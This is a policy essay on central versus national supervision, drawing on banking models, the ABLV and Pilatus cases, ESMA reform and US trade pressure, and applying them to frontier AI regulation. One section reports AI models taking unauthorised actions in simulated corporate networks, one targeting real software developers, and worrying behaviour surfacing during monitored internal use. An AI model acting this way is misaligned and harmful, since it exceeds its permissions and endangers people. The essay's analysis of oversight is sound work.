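Now a central supervisor takes over the decision. It is stricter, because takeovers cost it less or bank failures cost it more. The local supervisor still inspects, and passes on everything it finds, but the centre cannot see how hard it looked. In one of Carletti and colleagues' numerical examples, a takeover costs the centre about half what it costs the local supervisor. Their formulas then give these figures for two banks:

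| Chance that investments succeed | Bank with 10% capital | Bank with 30% capital |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own preference | 53% | 60% |
| Minimum for the local supervisor | 58% | 54% |
| Minimum for the central supervisor | 69% | 66% |

When the local supervisor decides, the bank with 10% capital raises its chance of success to 58% to avoid a takeover. When the central supervisor decides, avoiding a takeover would take 69%, which would cost the bank too much profit, so it goes back to 53%. That is too risky even for the local supervisor, which now has more reason to inspect. With the bank that has 30% capital, the local supervisor would rather not inspect, because it is content with a 60% chance of success and an inspection would let the central supervisor take the bank over.

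If the two supervisors disagree only slightly, the first effect is stronger. The extra takeovers involve banks close to the local supervisor's own limit, so it hardly minds them, while the banks that have stopped complying are clearly worth catching. It therefore puts in more effort, and banks become safer. As the disagreement grows, the local supervisor objects to more of the takeovers and objects more strongly to each. Eventually its effort falls, possibly to zero.

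The disagreement in this example is large enough to reduce effort from 4.1% to 1.5%. The share of banks that ignore the standard rises from 9% to 35%. The average chance of success falls from 67.2% to 66.8%. Without any supervision it would be 66.7%, so about two-thirds of the benefit of supervision disappears. Carletti and colleagues chose these numbers to show what can happen, not as estimates for any real supervisor.

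With the same numbers, there can also be an outcome with no inspections. If banks expect none, so many ignore the standard that an inspector would lose more from the takeovers it opposes than gain from those it wants. In that case, the centre would do better to let the local supervisor decide. As long as some inspection continues, the centre in this example prefers to keep control, because it can impose its stricter standard on the banks that get caught.

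If the centre is stricter because it worries more about failures, it also makes the banks it takes over safer than the local supervisor wants, so the local supervisor gains less even from takeovers it supports. Similarly, an inspector from state A might agree that Larkfield's model has a serious flaw but oppose the long delay that a central body would order.

Dell'Ariccia (2015), in *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union*, expects the conflict to be worst over banks that matter a lot to one country but little to the union as a whole, and in countries that can least afford a rescue. Lenient local supervision is a main reason to centralise, but the most lenient supervisors also have the most reason to stop inspecting.

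### An illustration with Larkfield

A simpler example, meant only as an illustration, shows how effort falls. It leaves out the rise in effort that a small disagreement can cause, because Larkfield does not react to stricter rules in this example.

Suppose officials from A inspect each new Larkfield model. Each model has a severe problem with probability 0.1, and catching one is worth 8 to the inspector. The inspector's effort, *e*, is the chance of detecting a problem if there is one, and it reduces the inspector's payoff by *e*²/2. If the inspector also decides what to do, the expected gain is 0.8*e* − *e*²/2, which is highest when effort is 0.8.

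Now a central body decides instead, and it also issues orders about moderate problems, which have probability 0.2. The inspector thinks these orders do more harm than good, and each one makes the inspector worse off by 2. The benefit of effort falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the inspector chooses an effort of 0.4. If moderate problems have probability 0.35, effort falls to 0.1.

| Who decides | Effort | Severe problems caught, as a share of all models | Moderate problems acted on, as a share of all models |
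|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector | 0.8 | 8% | 0% |
| The centre, with moderate problems at 0.2 | 0.4 | 4% | 8% |
| The centre, with moderate problems at 0.35 | 0.1 | 1% | 3.5% |

In the second row, the central body acts on 12% of models, compared with 8% when the inspector decides, but it catches half as many severe problems. The number of orders it issues is therefore a misleading measure of its performance.

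The central body could restore effort to 0.8 by promising to ignore moderate problems. But once an inspector had found one, the body would be tempted to break its promise, and inspectors would know this. The promise would also leave the moderate problems unsolved.

### ABLV and Pilatus Bank

The ECB depends heavily on national authorities for information about money laundering. In August 2017, it told a member of the European Parliament that preventing money laundering was not one of its tasks (ECB 2017). Within a year, cases at two banks had shown that this arrangement could cause problems.

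ABLV was Latvia's third-largest bank and had been under direct ECB supervision since November 2014. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN, a US Treasury agency, publicly accused it of money laundering, including links to North Korean weapons programmes. The bank's finances deteriorated within days. By 19 February, according to Agence Europe's *ECB imposes payments freeze on Latvian bank ABLV*, the ECB had called for a halt to the bank's payments and the Latvian authority had imposed one. The ECB then declared the bank failing or likely to fail.

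Nouy (2018), who chaired the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that the ECB had learned of problems at ABLV "on a number of occasions", and that the Latvian authority had investigated and fined the bank. The ECB took this into account in its annual review, but it could not investigate money laundering itself or establish that the bank had broken the rules. To withdraw a licence on these grounds, it needed a national authority to supply the evidence. If the evidence was too weak, it could only encourage the authority to investigate further.

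Bruegel's *Latvia's money laundering scandal* calls it striking that Americans, rather than local or European authorities, exposed the problems. FinCEN later withdrew its proposed measures against ABLV because of Latvia's reforms but maintained that its concerns had been justified, according to The Baltic Times' *FinCEN*.

National authorities supervised Pilatus, a small private bank in Malta, but the European Central Bank controlled its licence. Maltese officials inspected the bank in March 2016 and found grave weaknesses, especially in its checks on politically connected clients. The country's anti-money-laundering unit told the bank to review its procedures and client records. In *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17*, Astola (2017), then head of the European Commission's justice department, wrote that no further action seemed to have followed. She accepted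 that this leniency might have legitimate grounds but asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to investigate.

In July 2018 the EBA concluded that the unit had breached EU law and found "general and systematic shortcomings" in its work, according to The Malta Independent's *Pilatus Bank* (2018). US prosecutors had already charged the bank's owner with financial crimes, though they dropped the case in 2020. In June 2018 Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA (2018), cited that indictment and the bank's liquidity when it asked the ECB to withdraw the bank's licence. The ECB did so in November, more than two and a half years after the inspection.

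*Commissioners want EU action on money laundering* (The Shift News, 2018) reports that Nouy found it "embarrassing to depend on the United States to do the job". But neither case cleanly tests the Carletti model. Latvian and Maltese officials did inspect the banks, and there is no evidence that they inspected less thoroughly because they feared what the ECB would do. National authorities were also responsible for most decisions about money laundering, so the conflict over who decides was weaker than in the model.

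The cases involved problems that the model leaves out. In Latvia, the central supervisor had warnings but no power to investigate. In Malta, inspectors found serious failings, and the national authority asked for little in response. The model also assumes that local supervisors always pass on what they find. Andrea Enria, the EBA's chair, explained in its *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2018) that EU law did not positively require bank supervisors and anti-money-laundering supervisors to cooperate. Carletti and colleagues think that a model in which local supervisors could hide their findings would probably lead to similar conclusions.

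Enria also had significant concerns about how the MFSA had licensed and supervised Pilatus, but he closed that case because the law was too vague to establish a breach. Nouy suggested a European anti-money-laundering authority, which the EU has since created.

### Ways to depend less on local inspectors

Mixed teams, like the ECB's joint supervisory teams, make it harder for one country's officials to ignore a problem. If an inspector from A overlooks a flaw at Larkfield, a colleague from B may notice it. Mixed teams also need more travel and translation, and they take longer to agree. Officials from A may still dominate because they know the company best, and they still have careers at A's regulator to protect.

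A foreign team leader can set the questions and challenge the answers, but has to learn the company, and perhaps a language and a legal system, and depends on local staff until then. The German evidence suggests that a new leader alone is not enough, because the ECB seemed to make less difference where German officials still filled most of the team.

Rotating individual officials makes it harder for them to become too close to a company, but each departure takes away knowledge that may have taken years to build. Alternating inspections between authorities, as in US bank supervision, reveals how much their standards differ, but companies can prepare for the stricter one. A 12-month cycle would also be too slow for frontier AI, because a developer can release several models between visits.

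Central on-site inspectors prevent local officials from controlling how thorough inspections are, but they cost more, and companies may hide more from them. In *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*, Colliard (2017) finds that banks have less reason to conceal information from a lenient local supervisor than from a strict central one. Combining local and central supervision can therefore work best, with more central supervision where failures do more harm across borders.

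Direct data feeds let a central body see information before local officials can filter it. They are expensive to build but cheap to use, and inspectors can use them to decide where to look. However, they contain only data that the company records and that someone has thought to request.

Carletti and colleagues also consider the centre's power to take over supervision of a bank completely. This gives a local supervisor that wants to keep its role a reason to work harder. The power requires few resources if the centre never uses it, but local officials will take the threat seriously only if the centre has enough staff to carry it out.

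A frontier AI regulator should probably rely mainly on central inspectors with direct access to data, because there are few developers to cover and the possible harm crosses borders. Including national officials on inspection teams would still help, since they may know things that the central staff do not, but the regulator should be able to investigate on its own when national officials report nothing.

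### Examining a frontier developer

An unreleased model is the easiest thing for outsiders to test, if the developer allows it. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Germany's cybersecurity agency had only been able to discuss the model with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission had no access either, and in late May its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

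Even AISI's access depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that this raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. A supranational supervisor that relied on AISI would also have had no access to the model before that release.

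The European Commission has had compulsory powers since August, but a developer could argue that they do not cover models still in development. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points to the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A law that gave supervisors access from the start of training would avoid this argument.

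It would also let them follow a training run, which only the developer normally sees as it happens. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and a supervisor could test some of these for dangerous abilities while there was still time to change the plan. This would require staff who understand the developer's methods, and the tests could slow down a very expensive project.

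Internal logs may be even more useful, because they record what a model does when employees use it for work. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before allowing wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A short test by an outside institute would probably have missed it too.

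No team could read all of a large developer's logs, but a supervisor that relies on the company's summaries will mostly see what the company already considers important. It could instead choose random samples and run its own searches. To protect trade secrets and personal data, its officials could do this on the developer's computers, but they would need a way to check that the logs were complete.

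National AI security institutes already have skilled staff and working relationships with developers. But a supervisor that depends on them has to accept their priorities, and a government could tell its institute to stop helping. Developers that willingly share models with an institute that only gives advice may also become more reluctant if its findings go to a body that can delay a launch.

Contractors can provide expertise quickly, but much of what they learn leaves with them when the contract ends. They may also hope for work from the developer. A supervisor without its own experts would struggle to tell a careful report from a superficial one.

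The developer has the most complete information and can provide it fastest. But if it also chooses the tests and the evidence, the supervisor learns little about problems the developer has missed or would rather not discuss. Outside evaluators whom the developer admits voluntarily can see more, but only on terms the developer has accepted.

A central supervisor with its own testers would need very secure facilities, because careless testing of dangerous models could cause the kind of incident the supervisor is supposed to prevent. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models in simulated corporate networks and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one model, running without its safety filters, targeted real software developers.

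The supervisor could still use national institutes for much of the work if its own staff repeated a random share of their tests. In the Carletti model, local inspectors can reduce their effort because the central supervisor cannot observe it. If a national institute regularly found fewer problems than the central team in the same AI models, the supervisor would have reason to ask why and take over more of the testing.

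## Differences between member states

A central supervisor with its own inspectors still has to decide how strict to be, and its member states will disagree about that. A country that hosts a developer has jobs and tax revenue at stake, while one that only uses the models mostly sees the risks. In *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006) worked out when countries with different needs would want to share a regulator. They wrote about banks, but the same question arises in any industry whose risks cross borders.

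In their model, each national regulator cares about financial stability in its own country and the profits of its own banks, but ignores spillovers to other countries. As Dell'Ariccia explains, it does consider that its banks lose business to foreign competitors when its standards are strict. For both reasons, countries tend to set standards that are too lax. A central regulator would consider the effects in every country, but if it has to apply one standard to all of them, that standard will suit some countries badly.

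Dell'Ariccia and Marquez therefore expect unions mainly among countries that are closely linked and fairly similar. Beck, Silva Buston and Wagner provide some evidence for this in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*. Across 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013, bank supervisors were more likely to cooperate, and did so sooner and more closely, where the likely gains were larger. The data end before the euro area's supervisor began work, so they are better evidence about ordinary cooperation than about giving up control.

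### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two states each choose how strictly to supervise AI developers. State *i*'s payoff is −(*s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)² + *b*·*s*ⱼ, where *s* is a state's strictness, *a* is the strictness it prefers for itself, and *b* is what it gains from each extra unit of the other state's strictness. The lenient state prefers 4, the strict state prefers 6, and *b* is 3.

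Without a common supervisor, each state picks its preferred level, because its own strictness affects only the first part of its payoff. A supervisor maximizing the two states' total payoff would choose 6.5, which is the average of their preferred levels plus *b*/2. This raises the total by 2.5, but the strict state gains 7.25 and the lenient state loses 4.75.

The total gain from a common standard is (*b*² − *d*²)/2, where *d* is the gap between the preferred levels, so a common standard helps overall only if *b* is larger than *d*. Here *b* is 3 and *d* is 2. If *b* were 1.5, the union would lose 0.875 in total, and the states would do better to keep separate standards.

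The lenient state is hard to persuade because it already benefits from its neighbour's strictness of 6 without having to match it. The union gives it more protection only if the common standard is above 6, which is much stricter than the 4 it wanted. Under the standard that is best overall, it is better off only if *b* is more than about 4.2 times the gap, or about 8.5 in this case.

A compromise standard halfway between those of the two states would give the lenient state higher costs and less protection than before. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez reach the same result in their own model, where all countries prefer a union only if its standard is higher than that of the strictest member.

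Much of the difficulty comes from the uniform standard rather than from the common supervisor, as two alternatives show when *b* is 3:

| Arrangement | Strictness (lenient state, strict state) | Lenient state | Strict state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for both | 6.5, 6.5 | −4.75 | +7.25 | +2.5 |
| A minimum of 5.5 | 5.5, 6 | −2.25 | +4.5 | +2.25 |
| A separate standard for each | 5.5, 7.5 | +2.25 | +2.25 | +4.5 |

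The minimum standard achieves most of the total gain with less than half the loss to the lenient state. It is also more robust. If *b* were 1.5, a minimum of 4.75 would still raise the total slightly, while the best uniform standard would lower it.

Separate standards produce the best result, and both states gain without either paying the other. But they are hard to sustain, because companies in the strict state would complain of unfair treatment and every government would have a reason to claim that its circumstances called for leniency.

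Separate standards are also only partly possible for AI. If Larkfield trains a model with a dangerous flaw, hospitals using it in A, B and C all inherit that flaw. A supervisor could set common requirements for testing and security and still let each state decide, for example, whether its schools may use the model.

#### Whose preferences count

The example assumes that the lenient state's preferred level is what its people want, but it might instead reflect a regulator that is too close to the industry. Dell'Ariccia allows for this, since a regulator's concern for bank profits may be a sign of capture.

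Suppose people in the lenient state prefer a standard of 6, like their neighbours, but their regulator chooses 4 to please a local developer. The common standard of 6.5 then makes them better off by 5.25 instead of worse off by 4.75, but their government may still refuse to join. A government's opposition to a common supervisor is therefore poor evidence that the country would be worse off with one.

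#### States that stay outside

A union of only some states is harder to form and does little to attract the rest. Its members regulate more strictly, which puts their companies at a disadvantage against companies outside the union. States outside benefit from the stricter rules without sharing that disadvantage.

The example can be extended to include a third state, which also prefers 6, with each state benefiting from the strictness of both others. If the two strict states form a union, they raise their common standard to 7.5. The lenient state gains 9 by doing nothing. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez warn that ties to other countries may prevent a partial union, and that the lack of a partial union may then prevent a wider agreement.

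The example leaves out reasons a state might join anyway, such as access to experts, a say in decisions or entry to a market. Those reasons probably matter more for AI than they did in the model, because few states could supervise a frontier developer alone.

### Where EU states stand on AI

EU countries have different interests in frontier AI. France is home to Mistral and announced plans for €109 billion of private AI investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Germany has also had developers to protect, as in the 2023 dispute over foundation models. The Netherlands has a less direct stake through ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment and became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. Ireland has no frontier developer, but OpenAI and most of the large American platforms have their European base there.

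Many other states would like to attract the industry. The European Commission asked in 2025 who might build very large AI computing centres and received 76 expressions of interest, covering sites in 16 member states. A government competing for such a project has a reason to seem welcoming, even if it has no developer yet.

Member states also differ in their ability to supervise AI. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The Act gave every state until August 2025 to name its national authorities, and many missed the deadline. Zenner and Koomen write that most member states lack the expertise to supervise under the Act. In some countries, the data protection authority has taken on AI supervision in addition to its existing work.

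These differences do not divide the EU neatly into supporters and opponents of central supervision. Zenner and Koomen report that smaller states admit they cannot enforce all of the EU's digital laws alone, and that national governments have jointly called for stronger EU-level governance. But Germany defends the powers of its federal and state authorities. A small country with few experts and no developer has the most to gain from a central supervisor. Ireland is also small, but it would give up influence over American companies that are very important to its economy.

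Fear of American retaliation also complicates member states' positions. Europe relies on American companies for much of its digital infrastructure and on American security guarantees. A country near Russia may worry most about those guarantees, Germany about its exports, and Ireland about tax revenue from American companies. These fears could make a government want weak supervision. They could also make it prefer a central supervisor, because Washington would have less reason to punish one country for an order from Brussels.

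### The dispute over ESMA

EU governments have recently had to choose how much supervision of financial markets to give up. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) mostly coordinates national authorities and directly supervises only a few kinds of firm. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving it direct supervision of large cross-border market operators.

According to Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026), twelve governments wanted safeguards for their national authorities: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Sweden. France, the Netherlands and Romania had reservations. Ireland, which was chairing the meetings of EU ministers, drafted a compromise. The finance ministers agreed to it on 9 October 2026, with Belgium abstaining.

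Under the terms reported in The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, ESMA would supervise the most significant cross-border trading venues and the major institutions that hold securities or guarantee trades. It would also supervise the most significant crypto companies, rather than the whole sector as the Commission had wanted. A full-time executive board, with a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about these firms. National authorities would keep control of ESMA's rules, strategy and budget through a separate board.

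#### What each side wanted

Tageblatt's *Risiko scheint einstweilen gebannt* (2026) described the Commission's plans as posing some risk to Luxembourg's financial centre, but the country's finance minister accepted the compromise. Malta had earlier suggested that ESMA should help national authorities share knowledge but leave them to supervise crypto companies.

Belgium objected to exceptions for others while Euroclear, a large securities depository in Brussels, would come under ESMA and pay its fees. Deutsche Börse and the Spanish exchange operator might avoid this because they fall below the thresholds for trading activity and cross-border reach, according to UA.News' *Most EU finance ministers back ESMA oversight compromise*, citing Politico. Smaller states complained that this favoured the largest ones. The Commission would have to review the criteria for trading venues after two years,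 but changing them would take new legislation.

France wanted a stronger executive board and opposed a rule that would let nine national authorities demand that the board reconsider a draft decision. The compromise kept the rule but limited the delay and let ESMA act in an emergency. France also stands to gain from a larger ESMA in Paris. OMFIF's *Savings and investment union risks further stifling European growth* reports that several observers, including national authorities, suspected that the push for centralisation was meant to bring supervision to France. The account is not neutral, since one of its two authors works for a crypto industry association.

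The Commission said it could not support the result. Reporter.gr's *ΕΕ* quotes the responsible commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, warning that ESMA might become more expensive and bureaucratic without becoming effective. She hoped the European Parliament, which still had to agree its own position, would be more ambitious.

#### What the dispute suggests about AI

Opposition to ESMA extended beyond countries with lenient regulators. According to OMFIF, Germany wanted to keep crypto companies out of the move to central supervision, although its regulator has a reputation for being strict with them. A company under that regulator also preferred to stay there and denied that it was seeking lenient treatment. Governments can want to keep control for its own sake, or because they think their own officials supervise better.

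Member states may give up control of a new industry more easily than of an old one. In 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian authorities volunteered to centralise crypto supervision. A year later, the Italian and Austrian governments were among those asking for safeguards in a package that also covered exchanges and securities depositories. OMFIF suggests that crypto was too new to have entrenched interests. If that is right, an AI supervisor will be easier to create before more countries have developers and established authorities of their own.

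### Choosing which developers to centralise

States can limit how much authority they give up by centralising the supervision of only some companies. The bank supervisor and the ESMA compromise both rely heavily on size to choose them, but Colliard, in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*, finds that size is a poor guide. A larger bank does more damage if it fails, but it also has more reason to hide problems from a strict inspector. In the model, these two effects cancel out exactly. Colliard calls this a special case and notes evidence that supervising large banks costs less in proportion to their size.

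In deciding whether a developer needs a central supervisor, the share of the harm that falls on other countries matters more than the developer's size, because a larger share makes the home supervisor more lenient. Two-thirds of the expected harm from Larkfield's flawed model would fall outside its home state, A. Larkfield therefore needs a central supervisor, even if it is smaller than a developer whose customers are nearly all at home.

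Central supervision changes the outcome only when the central supervisor would act and the local one would not, so it does not always matter more when the risk is higher. Even a lenient local supervisor will close a bank in terrible condition, and no supervisor will close a sound one. Larkfield's flaw falls between these extremes, because fixing it costs more than the harm in A but less than the harm in all three states. The most dangerous model might fall outside this range, because A's own regulator would stop it.

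Colliard also warns against thresholds based only on past data. A bank with few foreign lenders stays under local supervision. Foreign investors may then avoid it because they distrust the local supervisor, so it never crosses the threshold. Central supervision and cross-border lending can both stay low even though everyone would be better off with more of each. The exemptions for exchanges with little cross-border business could have the same effect.

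For AI, a threshold based on the past would also respond slowly, because a developer's next model may be far more dangerous than its last. The AI Act partly avoids this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing-power threshold, so notice may be due before training ends. But governments would still argue over where to set the threshold, and the exemptions at ESMA suggest that large states with a company just above it would have a good chance of moving it.

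### Letting states opt in

The Single Supervisory Mechanism lets EU countries outside the euro join through "close cooperation". A country that joins this way must pass a law obliging its national authority to follow the ECB's instructions. The ECB then supervises the country's significant banks by instructing that authority, not the banks themselves. The country gets a vote on the Supervisory Board but no seat on the Governing Council, which makes the final decisions.

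To make up for this, the founding regulation gives the country an unusual right to leave. If the country disagrees with a draft decision, it has five working days to explain why to the Governing Council. If the Council adopts the decision anyway, the country can end the cooperation immediately and does not have to follow that decision. After three years, it can also leave without a dispute. A country that leaves must wait three years before rejoining.

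Only Bulgaria and Croatia have ever joined the ECB's banking supervision through close cooperation, both in October 2020 as part of their preparations to adopt the euro. The ECB first reviewed their largest banks and found two Bulgarian banks short of capital. Croatia has used the euro since 2023 and Bulgaria since January 2026, so no country now takes part through close cooperation. Sweden and Denmark considered joining but stayed out.

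Bulgaria and Croatia joined because they wanted something else that came with central supervision, and no country joined for the supervision alone. This fits the theory, though the sample is small.

An AI supervisor could offer similar benefits, such as shared testing facilities or easier access to a common market. But it should not copy the exit rule, because a state that was home to a single developer could then leave on the day the supervisor decided to delay that developer's model. A better rule would make a departing state wait perhaps a year before leaving and keep it bound by every decision already under way. This would make some states more reluctant to join, but it would give the supervisor real authority over those that joined.

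### Paying states to join

In the worked example, the strict state gains 7.25 from the union and the lenient state loses 4.75. If the strict state paid the lenient state 6, both would be 1.25 better off. The euro area made a similar bargain in 2012, when states accepted supervision in return for shared money. Payments cannot make both states better off if the union causes them a combined loss, as it does when *b* is 1.5.

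Payments between governments may not reach the people who bear the costs. *The Limits to Partial Banking Unions* (Foarta, 2018) models a union in which a central body sets how much one country pays another for bank rescues, but the receiving government decides who gets the money. Politicians can divert some of it to projects that benefit only themselves. The receiving country then has to carry a larger share of the rescue costs to make up for the waste, and its citizens can end up worse off than with no union.

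Limits on government borrowing do not solve the problem, because they leave the receiving country with less of its own money for rescues, so it may have to cut public services more. In a 2016 version of the paper, Foarta finds that such limits can help if countries accept them as a condition of joining and reduce politicians' opportunities to divert money. Foarta's example of political waste is Spain, where local politicians merged failing savings banks along party and regional lines. The mergers created larger troubled banks and made the eventual rescue more expensive.

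The same thing could happen if richer states paid a developer's home state to accept strict supervision of AI. The government might pass the money to that developer as a subsidy, which would help it grow without making anyone safer. Compensation in kind would be harder to divert. The supervisor could, for example, place a testing centre in the home state or give its universities computing time. It could also tie payments to costs that officials can check, such as extra security.

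### Votes in a union with few developers

Voting rules affect how strict the common standard is. With *b* at 3, the lenient state would vote for a common standard of 5.5 and the strict state for 7.5. Even at 5.5, the lenient state is 3.75 worse off than on its own, so a voting rule that favours it would reduce its losses but would not give it a reason to join.

An AI supervisor would also lack a restraint on voting that the bank supervisor has. Each country has one vote in the bank supervisor and every country has significant banks, so a member that supports a harsh precedent knows that it may one day apply to a bank at home. Most members of an AI supervisor would have no frontier developer. Because the outcome would hardly affect their companies, they could vote for strict orders or trade their votes for favours on other matters.

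Developers' home states would probably ask for more voting weight. If the supervisor copied the rule that EU ministers use for most laws, a decision would need the support of 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population, and it would take at least four states to block it. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, have almost half of the EU's population, so they could block an order against a developer with any fourth state. With equal votes and a simple majority, the three would have three of the 27 votes.

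Under the ESMA compromise, a third of the national authorities can ask for a decision to be reconsidered but cannot veto it. Twelve governments wanted national safeguards in that dispute, so finding the nine authorities needed might not be difficult. Even a short delay could defeat the purpose of an order if the developer released its model in the meantime. An AI supervisor could decide on tests and requests for information by simple majority, and allow one quick reconsideration of an order to withdraw a model. An order to postpone a launch would have to take effect at once and stay in force while members reconsidered it.

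## Protecting the supervisor from governments

A government that expects to lose a vote on the supervisor's board has other ways to change the result. It can try to choose who chairs the board, remove an inconvenient chair, cut the supervisor's budget or tell officials what to decide. If that fails, it can press for a change in the law. A government outside the union has less access to the supervisor, but it can threaten tariffs.

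ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) have rules against several of these tactics. The EU founded AMLA in June 2024 to supervise 40 complex cross-border financial groups. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief by Mario Mariniello, describes most of the rules in this table:

| Channel of pressure | Safeguard | Rule at ESMA or AMLA |
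|---|---|---|
| Appointing a friendly chair | Several bodies share the choice | For AMLA, the Commission proposes candidates, the European Parliament examines them and the Council appoints one. ESMA's chair needs the Parliament's approval. |
| Dismissing the chair | Fixed term and narrow grounds for removal | Both agencies: only for serious misconduct, or if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the job |
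| Cutting the budget | Fees from supervised firms | Both charge fees in proportion to the expected cost of supervision |
| Giving instructions | A ban on instructions, and decision-makers with no other employer | The Commission cannot instruct AMLA, whose chair and five full-time independent members decide on penalties |
| Rewriting the law | A demanding procedure for amendments | No special protection |
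| Threatening tariffs | Keeping enforcement away from trade negotiators | Neither agency negotiates trade |

When several institutions share the choice of a chair, a candidate can be appointed even if their own government objects. In 2019 Romania tried to stop its former anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, from becoming the first European Chief Prosecutor. She got the job because the European Parliament and enough other governments supported her.

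ESMA's chair serves for five years and can be reappointed once, so a chair who wants a second term has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who decide on it. The chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board can serve only one term and so does not have this incentive. An AI supervisor would do better to copy the ECB's rule, perhaps with a longer term so that it does not lose an experienced chair too soon.

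National governments can also put pressure on ESMA indirectly, because the heads of the national regulators decide on its fines. AMLA avoids this by giving such decisions to people who do not work for a national authority. Fees protect both agencies from pressure by finance ministers but make them depend on the firms they supervise.

### Evidence that independence matters

The closest evidence comes from competition authorities, which investigate powerful companies and often displease governments. Bruegel summarises three studies. Koop and Hanretty (2018) found that, in 30 OECD countries, authorities with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work. Ma (2010) found that real independence improved the enforcement of antitrust and merger law, but that the effect disappeared where an authority was independent only on paper and the government kept some political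 control. Guidi (2015) confirmed this in a study of competition policy in the EU.

These results partly conflict, because Koop and Hanretty measured independence on paper and did find a benefit. This may be because they compared it with a ranking of reputation, and people may think well of an authority partly because it looks independent. Countries that write strong protections into law may also be the most likely to respect them. Koop and Hanretty found that larger authorities ranked higher too, so money and staff may explain some of the apparent effect of independence in less careful comparisons.

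A 2022 survey by Koop and Jordana covers regulators of finance and of utilities such as electricity. Most of the studies in it found either that independence improved regulation or that it made no measurable difference. These findings make a reasonable case for independence, though they give little reason to expect large benefits from it.

Politicians can also influence an agency without giving it orders. Mehta and colleagues (2020) found that US antitrust authorities were relatively favourable to mergers in the home districts of powerful members of the congressional committees that oversaw the authorities. These politicians could not approve mergers themselves, but they could ask awkward questions at hearings, which officials may have wanted to avoid.

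A good founding law is only the first step in making an AI supervisor independent. A record of deciding against the wishes of the largest member states, and of continuing investigations despite ministers' complaints, would be better evidence of independence.

### American pressure on the Commission

The European Commission enforces the EU's digital laws and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies affected by those laws are based. Besides the AI Act, it enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks online. The US government has objected strongly to both.

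#### What is on the record

In late 2025 the United States openly asked for concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. That December the Trump administration threatened measures against European companies, including Mistral, if the EU continued fines and lawsuits that the administration called discriminatory. It then restricted visas for Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the DSA, and for several civil society leaders. The European Commission (2026) condemned the travel bans as a dangerous precedent that undermined the EU's independence.

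The dispute grew in July 2026. Members of Congress wanted an investigation under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). The Commission fined Google €890 million that month, and the US Trade Representative responded that the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). Trump then announced an investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*) and promised new tariffs in retaliation for the fine (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026).

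Four months later, the investigation had apparently not begun. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, citing a Politico story with three unnamed sources, reported that the United States was preparing to investigate digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia. The new tariffs that the United States proposed on the EU in late November came from a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026), so they are not evidence that Washington had carried out its threat over Google.

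#### What people allege

The Commission's private reaction is much harder to establish. Bertuzzi, in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, mentions media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied in 2025 to delay a penalty against Google because he feared for the trade truce. Zenner and Koomen write that in early 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered a delay to another Google fine, which competition officials had already prepared. More than 30 campaign groups protested, but they too relied on press reports.

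Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* reports that an unnamed European official told the Financial Times the Commission avoids "unnecessary provocations" in technology. The newspaper reported that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American cases for 18 months. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure stops it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true, since an official can open a case and then let it move slowly.

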